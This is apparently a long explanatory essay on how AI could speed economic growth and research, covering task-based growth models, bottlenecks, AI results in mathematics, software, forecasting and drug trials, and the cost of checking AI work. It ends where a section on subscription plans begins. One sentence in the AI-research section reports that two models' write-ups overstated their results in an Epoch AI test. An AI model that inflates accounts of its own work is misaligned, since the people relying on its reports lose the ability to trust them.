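Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million a year on people and $1 million on machines. If the machines become infinitely productive, their tasks no longer hold research back, and it becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also needs to spend almost nothing on machines, so it can spend the spare $1 million on people. That gives it 1.5 times as much human work, which makes research 2.25 times as fast overall (1.5 × 1.5). Jones and Tonetti include only the first gain, because they hold the output of every other task fixed. For any elasticity below 1, Benjamin Jones's method gives an answer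 1/(1 − *s*) times as large as theirs, where *s* is the machines' initial share of spending.

Each assumption suits its own subject better than it would suit the other. One laboratory can hire more chemists at the usual wage, but if every laboratory tried to, wages would rise and the gain would shrink, because there are only so many trained chemists. In the whole economy, people whose cognitive work AI took over would eventually find other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, did them as well as the people already there, and had the tools and buildings they needed, output would rise by 125% instead of 50%. Retraining takes time, so the gain would probably start near 50% and grow over the years.

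### Simulations of the next decades

A calculation that fixes which tasks machines do leaves out the most important part of the optimists' argument, that machines keep taking on more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A firm gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. It gains later, as the machine improves. By their estimate, if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth (the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain).

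Their simulations extend this process into the future. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the version of March 2026, they consider two cases:

- AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.
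- Machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Charles Jones (2026) calls the second case "Moore's Law everywhere" in his slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. By May, the growth rates for this case had risen to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%. An economy growing by 13% a year doubles in less than six years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

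Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they eventually can, growth explodes in both cases. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose a rate of 0.5% a year "via introspection". Under their formula, infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times as rich, which ordinary growth of 2% a year would achieve in 65 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, whether those last tasks are ever automated makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the essay of the same title, Jones writes that the large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of tasks.

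Jones and Tonetti also calculate an index of how strongly the process reinforces itself. Growth accelerates without limit if the index is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The index is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the historical one. In the historical case growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very slow transition. Since 0.95 is so close to 1, a fairly small error in the data could change the result from steady to accelerating growth.

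### The weak link in the data

The automation data could easily contain errors of that size. No statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in past decades. From the answers, they calculated that American business automates about 1.7% of its remaining human tasks each year. They call this a "heroic measurement", and in the January version of the paper they warned that their use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results.

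They also tested what would happen if ChatGPT's automation rates were twice the true ones. The estimated lower bound on machines' advantage over people in American business then falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The true advantage could still be large, but the data would no longer show it. By the paper's approximate formula, halving the automation rate would also cut the feedback index in the historical case from about 1 to about 0.6.

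The results differ between the January and March versions. In January, the index in the main simulation was above 1, and income in 2060 was 19% above its trend. In March, the index in the historical case was below 1, and the gain was 13%. In both versions, growth accelerates slowly if AI automates tasks at the historical rate.

The list of tasks is also a problem, because ChatGPT had to choose tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950. A new kind of work therefore counts only as a new way of doing an old task. Jones and Tonetti imposed this restriction to keep the model simple, but it means the model leaves out AI that creates an industry nobody has thought of.

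### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts the January version as a history of automation but doubts that it can predict what AI will do. One of his objections is that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies can choose to work on whatever is holding them back.

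The task model itself implies a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. In the example with two tasks and a θ of −1, a machine that does one task instantly brings total output close to 2. Improving that machine further adds almost nothing, but doubling output at the other task now doubles the total. As AI makes cognitive work cheap, most of the remaining profit would come from speeding up trials, construction and other slow steps, and much of the world's AI could work on them.

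But companies have long had this incentive, and some bottlenecks remain. In housing, for example, better building methods do not remove the neighbours' objections. Directed research would help most with technical obstacles, such as a slow laboratory test, and least where someone has to give permission.

Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. This gap matters because AI research is mostly cognitive work and could speed up far more than drug research. In the table above, better AI moves a field to the right, where the gains soon level off. A field moves down the table only when AI takes over more kinds of task. Self-improvement would therefore transform other fields only if it made AI broader as well as more skilled. It may well do so, because AI developers can work on new abilities as well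 as existing ones.

Coey's most damaging objection may be that AI could change numbers the model treats as fixed. One is φ, which describes how much harder research becomes as knowledge accumulates. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2 from earlier work, so doubling the stock of ideas cuts the yield of a given research effort by three-quarters. Coey suggests that AI might help scientists find and combine earlier results. If this raised φ to −1, doubling the stock would cut the yield by only half, and the feedback index in the historical case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode even without the rapid progress of the computer case. Nobody has measured whether AI has changed φ, and Coey says only that anecdotes are accumulating.

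He also doubts that people and machines simply replace one another. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never make people better at the tasks they keep. In practice, a nurse might care for more patients with an AI system monitoring their vital signs. If such help let people improve by 2% a year at the last tasks left to them, instead of the 0.5% that Jones and Tonetti assume, long-run growth could not fall below about 2%.

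### Digital workers and robots

Coey proposes adding "digital workers" to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which the slow growth of human labour is the main drag on the economy. Companies could add digital workers by buying more chips. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links computing power, algorithms and automation to economic growth in this way. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Readers can change the assumptions in an online simulator. The model is useful for seeing how quickly growth could accelerate if enough computing power can automate nearly everything, but it does not show whether it can.

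Digital workers alone would not remove the bottlenecks. They can do only what a person could do from a computer, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about a third of the economy. With an elasticity of ½, an unlimited supply of them would raise output by 50%, or by 125% if everyone they replaced found equally productive work elsewhere. Digital researchers might also raise the rate of growth by inventing things, including the robots that much of this disagreement is about.

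In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Peter McCluskey (Bayesian Investor) expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% under "Moore's Law everywhere". He attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around the end of this decade, while he thinks Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. He thinks robots now learn well enough that the main constraint is ordinary hardware engineering.

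McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are not human. That goes too far, because an economy short of electricity would still depend on how well other things could replace it. But he is right that growth would then depend on how fast a different scarce input can grow. Human skill improves by perhaps 0.5% a year, while electricity supply could grow many times faster because robots can build more power stations.

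Jones and Tonetti expect slow change because American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. McCluskey replies that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when single-purpose systems gave way to systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show such a break. This is a fair criticism of the data, but it isn't evidence that the break has happened. McCluskey's main evidence is METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and he only assumes that the trend extends to physical ones.

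### Growth without the slow parts

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. McCluskey replies that industry can expand without several of these. Professional sport, for example, is not needed for robots to build mines, factories and more robots.

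The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, makes the same distinction formally. In his model of an economy with AGI, growing computing power eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, while people may keep some "supplementary" work, which is not. Output then grows with computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. These are long-run results that assume AGI can do all bottleneck work, so they do not show how soon this would happen.

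If they are right about which tasks matter, factories could multiply while kindergartens stayed much as they are. This might not amount to 30% growth, because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by spending on each. Suppose automated industries grow by 40% a year and human care by 1%. If each receives half of spending, the economy grows by about 20%. If automated goods become so cheap that they receive only a tenth of spending, it grows by about 5%, even though the factories are growing as fast as before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. McCluskey could therefore be right about robots but wrong about the growth rate, although automated industries' share of spending might stay high if investors kept putting their profits into more factories and robots.

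The growth rate may not be the right measure for the panacea view. A cure for dementia would remove the need for someone to sit with the patient at night, but might add little to national income. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. In Benjamin Jones's model, progress can be measured in years of healthy life as easily as in dollars, but the bottlenecks in medical research still apply.

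### Measurements that would help decide

Researchers could estimate θ for machines directly. Benjamin Jones proposes experiments in which they vary how well AI does one part of a research project and measure how much the whole project improves. For example, a drug company could give some teams a much better AI for designing molecules and leave everything else the same. If design had taken a third of those teams' time and the AI made it much faster, but they finished their projects only 10% faster, the bottlenecks would be strong. Repeating this in several fields would show whether −1 is typical and where it is badly wrong.

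The usual AI benchmarks are a poor substitute because they report the share of questions that a model gets right, which is an ordinary average, with a θ of 1. A model that does nine steps of a ten-step experiment perfectly and always ruins the tenth would score 90% but never complete an experiment by itself. A better benchmark would divide whole projects into steps and compare the cost and success of AI and people at each one. PaperBench, which Jones gives as an example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The same approach in a biology laboratory could show whether AI and robots are near the 53% of human tasks that a tenfold acceleration would require.

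Estimating how far bottlenecks limit the gain across the whole economy first requires a record of automation that does not come from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry but decided the task was too large. A careful study of two or three industries would at least show whether ChatGPT's automation rates were wrong by a factor of two.

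The share of income that goes to computing would also help show whether AI is taking over new tasks. In the task model, that share falls as machines improve and rises as new tasks are automated. If it keeps falling as AI gets cheaper, AI is probably improving mainly at tasks that computers already do. A large and lasting rise in the income that companies earn from AI would suggest that AI is taking over new tasks quickly. Spending on new data centres is weaker evidence, because investors may be wrong about what they will earn.

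McCluskey, whose forecast has the earliest date, expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list that are needed for growth. Rewiring a renovated building is the clearest example, because the work is physical, every building is different and industry cannot expand without electricians. If robots can do this work for less than electricians charge by about 2030, the historical automation rate will be a poor guide to the following decade.

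## Which fields AI has changed so far

By the end of 2026, AI had changed some fields far more than others, which provides some evidence about bottlenecks. It had settled famous problems in mathematics and rewritten large programs, but the US drug regulator had not approved any drug that AI discovered. The contrast is easier to explain after comparing what AI has achieved in each field, how easily people can check a result, and what still takes time.

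### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI has made the most progress in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians can match two spaces continuously, which allows creases, or smoothly, which does not. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the work fills six papers and that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

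An internal Anthropic model overturned two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers assumed that no method could have a smaller exponent. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, and reduces the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

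These results matter a lot to theorists, who had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, but they make almost no practical difference. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, even if the method adds no overhead. Halving the steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

Once a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it with little human effort. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and confirming it takes far less time than understanding the proof.

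In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The history of mathematics supports them. Failed attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped create algebraic number theory, which turned out to be more useful than the theorem. If an AI had supplied the proof in 1840, mathematicians might have developed that theory much later.

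But people can also learn from a machine's proof, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did when they improved one. The declaration is therefore a better argument about how mathematicians should use AI than about how much AI has changed their field. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine (November 2026), in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

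### Software

In 2026 engineers used AI to rewrite very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's Claude rewrote the original's about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub's larger, slower project rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At an assumed $200,000 per person a year, a team of five would have cost $1 million to $2 million over that time.

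Nobody can have read all of this code carefully in 11 days, which contain only 264 hours. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 2,700 hours to read 535,000 lines. Rewrites are possible at this speed because the old program shows what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same tests and compare the results. A new product is much harder to check because somebody must first decide what counts as correct. Even for a rewrite, tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and some of those appear only after months of use.

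A rewrite may make a program faster or more secure, but it does much the same as before. The speed of the project is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI can produce software that people didn't already have. Consistent with this, Narayanan observes that teams release products only moderately faster, although AI writes nearly all their code.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, in effect giving people an extra day's warning.

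Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting a storm's path were up to 30% smaller at five days. If the official forecast missed by 200 miles, an error 30% smaller would be 140 miles. But the model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts at predicting storms' strength. These figures cover part of a single season, and one unusual storm can noticeably change a season's average.

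Forecasters can check each forecast against the actual weather within days and at no extra cost, and developers can test a new model on decades of past storms in an afternoon. Responding to a forecast is slower. Officials still have to decide whom to evacuate, and a family without a car needs a lift however accurate the forecast is.

### AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although each had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The two models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

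This is evidence that AI cannot yet replace the people who invent training methods. But it covers only one task, and AI may greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments, even without inventing anything.

Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about how much AI speeds up its progress. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google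 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

Both statements could be true. If AI offset a slowdown caused by good ideas becoming harder to find, the index would have risen steadily even though AI was helping. AI's contribution might also have grown between the two statements. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, but those measurements may already be out of date.

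Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong AI's contribution would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms directly raise the pace of further improvement. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. *b* is the effect of a 1% rise in AI's capability on that pace, and *c* is the effect of 1% better algorithms on capability. All three can change, and *b* will fall if bottlenecks limit what AI adds to research.

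Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but the acceleration would fade without more people or chips. The 9% figure is rough, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at the narrow skills that AI research requires without improving as quickly at other valuable work.

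### Drugs in human trials

Drugs are a harder test of AI because developers have to try them on people. A drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. The regulator then reviews the results.

IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, reports a count of AI-enabled drugs presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The count included 117 drugs, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, though completing a phase does not mean passing it. Any such count also depends on which drugs the person counting treats as AI-enabled, because the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't record whether a developer used AI.

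The FDA had approved no AI-discovered drugs by the autumn of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. But it is debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib. The company Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that biologists already knew. Nimbus's head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

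Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. A Phase 3 trial began treating patients in September 2026 and should produce its main results in October 2029. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, is also in Phase 3, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

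There have been failures too. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

### Better molecules, the same biology

AI-discovered drugs have done unusually well in Phase 1 trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which found that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. For all drugs between 2014 and 2023, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the success rate at 47% in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2, 55% in Phase 3 and 92% at regulatory review, which gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval.

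The Phase 1 result is too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the Phase 2 result. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time. The investment-data company PitchBook nevertheless reads 40% as an improvement on an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Researchers would need about 115 Phase 2 results to distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 28% by the usual statistical standards.

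A newer comparison suggests the same. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies that used AI with similar companies that did not. The AI programmes had a Phase 1 success rate of 75%, well above that of their peers, but did no better in Phase 2. The sample was small, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to judge. Industry-wide success rates did not change.

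*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, and AI has become good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if it blocks a protein that doesn't cause the illness.

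The Phase 1 advantage may also be partly due to the choice of targets. Most of the AI programmes in Roland's comparison designed new molecules for known targets, and drugs are less likely to cause unexpected side effects when earlier drugs have already acted on the same target. A fair test would compare molecules designed with and without AI for the same targets.

### If discovery took no time

Insilico took about 18 months to find a target and produce a finished molecule for rentosertib, work that usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Trials have not sped up in the same way. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at the trial company IQVIA, reports that clinical development averaged 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025,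 up from 14.9. Estimates for earlier periods are similar. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from Phase 1 to approval in 2011 to 2020, and *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development.

According to the FDA, Phase 1 takes several months, Phase 2 up to two years and Phase 3 one to four years. Even at their longest, the three phases total less than seven years, so a large part of the ten years goes to planning, review and waiting between trials.

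Suppose a successful drug takes 4.5 years to discover and 10 years to develop clinically, for a total of 14.5 years. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take 10 years, which is 31% less. Discovery in 18 months, as with rentosertib, would save three years.

If AI also halved the failure rate at every stage, success would rise from 47% to 73.5% in Phase 1, from 28% to 64% in Phase 2, from 55% to 77.5% in Phase 3 and from 92% to 96% at review. A drug's chance of passing all four would rise from 6.7% to 35%. Patients would wait much less time for a drug that works, although a drug that would have succeeded anyway would arrive no sooner.

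The size of the effect depends on how many drugs developers test at once. If a team tests one at a time and looks for another only after a failure, its average wait for an approval is

*W* = (*d* + *t*₁ + *p*₁*t*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*t*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*t*₄) / (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)

where *d* is the time for discovery, *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the lengths of the three phases and the review, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are their success rates. The top line is the average time each attempt takes, allowing for the fact that most stop early. The table assumes that the four stages take two, three, four and one years, including the gaps between them. It also gives the chance that at least one of ten drugs succeeds if developers start all ten together and their chances are independent.

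| | Usual | Instant discovery | Half the failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a drug that succeeds at the first attempt | 14.5 years | 10 years | 14.5 years | 10 years |
| Chance that one drug succeeds | 6.7% | 6.7% | 35% | 35% |
| Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | 50% | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Average wait, testing one drug at a time | 128 years | 60 years | 31 years | 18 years |

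Halving the failures helps more than making discovery instant. For a common disease, the waits in the last row are longer than real ones because many teams usually work on it at once. They are more realistic for a rare disease with one small team.

If every team matched the gains AI has shown so far, discovering drugs in 18 months and succeeding in Phase 1 75% of the time, the chance of approval would rise to 10.6% and the average wait would fall from 128 years to 63. Most of the remaining failures would be in Phase 2.

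### The dispute over promised cures

Many doctors reject Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. After he told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade, the German politician and epidemiologist Karl Lauterbach and other doctors called the timeline impossible, as Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports. Drug company executives have also said that AI cannot bypass trials and approvals, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

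In *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, Huffington (2026) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who says there is no precedent for new drugs changing everything within five or ten years. That is true, but a lack of precedent would count against any forecast about a new technology. Huffington also quotes Catharine Young of Harvard, who objects more specifically that cancer is more than 200 diseases with different causes. At the usual success rate, developers would have to test about 3,000 drugs to average one approval for each of 200 diseases. If AI halved failures, they would need about 570. Many of those approvals would be for treatments that prolong life but do not cure the disease.

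Huffington argues that AI cannot cure all disease because the way people live causes an estimated 80% of chronic disease and premature death. Drugs are therefore not the only way to improve health, but they can still help, because a drug can treat a disease whatever caused it. Statins, for example, reduce heart attacks both in people who eat badly and in people who eat well.

The optimists reply that better drugs would need shorter trials. About 70% of patients responded to zasocitinib, for example, and 12% to placebo, so some eight patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the benefit, which was visible after 16 weeks. Yet even with an effect this large and quick to appear, an approval in early 2027 would come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, though that is well below the usual time. Most of that time went on things other than waiting to see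 whether the drug worked, including safety tests in many more people.

Less time can be saved when a disease progresses slowly. The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will treat about 320 patients at 47 centres for a year each, because lung scarring develops gradually. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts. Rentosertib first entered human trials in 2021, so approval would come eight or nine years later even if everything went well. Recruitment is the obvious delay for GB-0895. Its two trials need 786 patients each, and Generate expects to finish enrolling them in the first half of 2028, more than two years after dosing the first patient.

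AI might find those patients faster. Companies already use it to identify suitable patients, prepare trial sites and handle data, and the IQVIA executive thinks it could also reduce the idle time between trials. IQVIA sells such services, and the ten-year average for 2025 shows that these services had not yet shortened development overall. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but that few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would fundamentally disrupt the industry once it had more data on cells and populations, faster regulation and eventually quantum computing. But Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital feared that AI would help with statistics and paperwork but not with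 the most expensive work, such as negotiating with hundreds of trial sites and enrolling their patients.

More drug candidates could even make matters worse. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 trials to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. If AI doubled the number of candidates but trial capacity and success rates stayed the same, the number of new medicines would not change, and the queue would grow. Extra candidates help only if developers can tell which ones are worth testing.

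A new research tool could matter more than any single drug. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. Amodei thinks this kind of discovery drives most progress in biology. But the first treatment based on CRISPR won approval in late 2023, eleven years after researchers showed that it could cut chosen pieces of DNA. A similar delay would put the first treatment based on Claude's discovery in 2037, just after the decade in which Amodei says AI could cure most major diseases.

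### Whether cheap checking explains the pattern

AI has done best where people can check its work at low cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a theory of why, based on comparing the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of doing the task, but verification depends on human time and experience. They argue that this is why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

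The cost of automating a task and the cost of checking the result divide work into four kinds. If AI can do a task cheaply and people can afford to check it, companies can safely automate it. If AI can do the task cheaply but checking costs too much, companies may use the output unchecked and leave others to bear the harm from mistakes. People keep the work that is hard to automate, whether or not it can be checked. Catalini and colleagues expect more work to become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because AI's abilities are increasing faster than people's capacity to check its output.

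Easy checking also helps developers train AI, which this theory of adoption does not emphasise. A developer can let an AI attempt millions of problems and train it on the attempts that pass. This makes the AI more capable, whereas users' ability to check its work makes them more willing to rely on it. Lean makes both possible in mathematics, and automated tests do the same in software.

| Field | How people check a result | Time for one check | What still takes time |
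|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks a formal proof | Minutes to hours | Understanding the proof and building on it |
| Software | Automated tests | Minutes to hours | Deciding what to build and finding faults that tests miss |
| Hurricanes | Comparison with the storm's actual path | Seconds for past storms, days for new ones | Evacuation |
| AI research | Training a model and testing it | Hours to months | Finding good ideas and paying for experiments |
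| Drug safety | Phase 1 trials | Months | Watching for rare or delayed harm |
| Drug benefit | Phase 2 and 3 trials | Years | Recruiting and treating patients |

Drug trials are good evidence that AI helps most where results are easier to check. The same companies, using similar AI, have improved on the usual results in Phase 1, where laboratory tests can check most of a molecule's properties before the trial, but not clearly in Phase 2, where only patients can show whether the drug works. Mathematics fits the same pattern. AI has advanced fastest on proofs, which people can check, and the Fields medallists doubt that it has done as much for understanding, which nobody knows how to score.

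But being able to check results easily does not guarantee progress. In Epoch AI's test, the models could measure how well each training method worked, yet they achieved little of the human method's gain. Every experiment cost money, so they could not try millions of ideas and had to guess which ones were worth testing. A check that takes a second allows a model to try far more ideas than one that takes an hour of expensive computing, though both may be cheap compared with a clinical trial.

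An easy way to check new answers isn't always necessary either, because AI can sometimes learn from results that earlier researchers have already collected. Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months, but AlphaFold could learn to predict structures because biologists had spent decades determining them and had put them in a public database. Hurricane models likewise learned from decades of weather records.

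This suggests a rival explanation, that AI advances fastest where data are plentiful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews research on this "streetlight effect", named after the person who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. One study it cites found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics under study narrowed by 4.63%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the first figure doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. But AI can also open up new areas of research. After AlphaFold's second version appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had previously been unknown.

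The two explanations, plentiful data and easy checking, are difficult to separate because easy checking produces plentiful data. AlphaZero could easily check its results but had no human games to learn from, while AlphaFold had data but new checks were expensive. Their success suggests that either can be enough. Bazzichi and colleagues review research on drug companies which suggests that both play a role. AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and for companies whose experts knew enough to reject its false leads.

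People also use AI where its answers are hard to check. Many doctors ask chatbots about treatment, although it may take weeks to discover that an answer was wrong. This is an exception to the claim that people adopt AI only where they can check it, but Catalini and colleagues predict such use and consider it dangerous. Wide use of AI in a field is therefore poor evidence that AI works well there.

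Their claim that human time limits verification is too strong for some fields. Lean checks a proof without a person reading every line, and Sumner's tests checked far more code than one engineer could have read. Catalini and colleagues warn that when one AI checks another, both may miss the same errors. Lean avoids this problem because it applies fixed logical rules, but medicine has no equivalent.

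That leaves Phase 2 without cheap checks or enough data. The additional data on cells and populations that Nelsen wants would help with the shortage, and researchers could collect much of it without testing new drugs. But data on healthy cells and untreated patients show what accompanies a disease more readily than what causes it. Researchers usually have to block a protein in patients and wait to see whether doing so helps.

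## What subscriptions cost, what they buy and who pays

People get only as much AI as their plan includes, whatever it can do for medicine or software. In late 2026 the leading AI companies gave away a capable chatbot, sold most access to their strongest models by subscription, and billed many large businesses by the token.

### The plans on sale in late 2026

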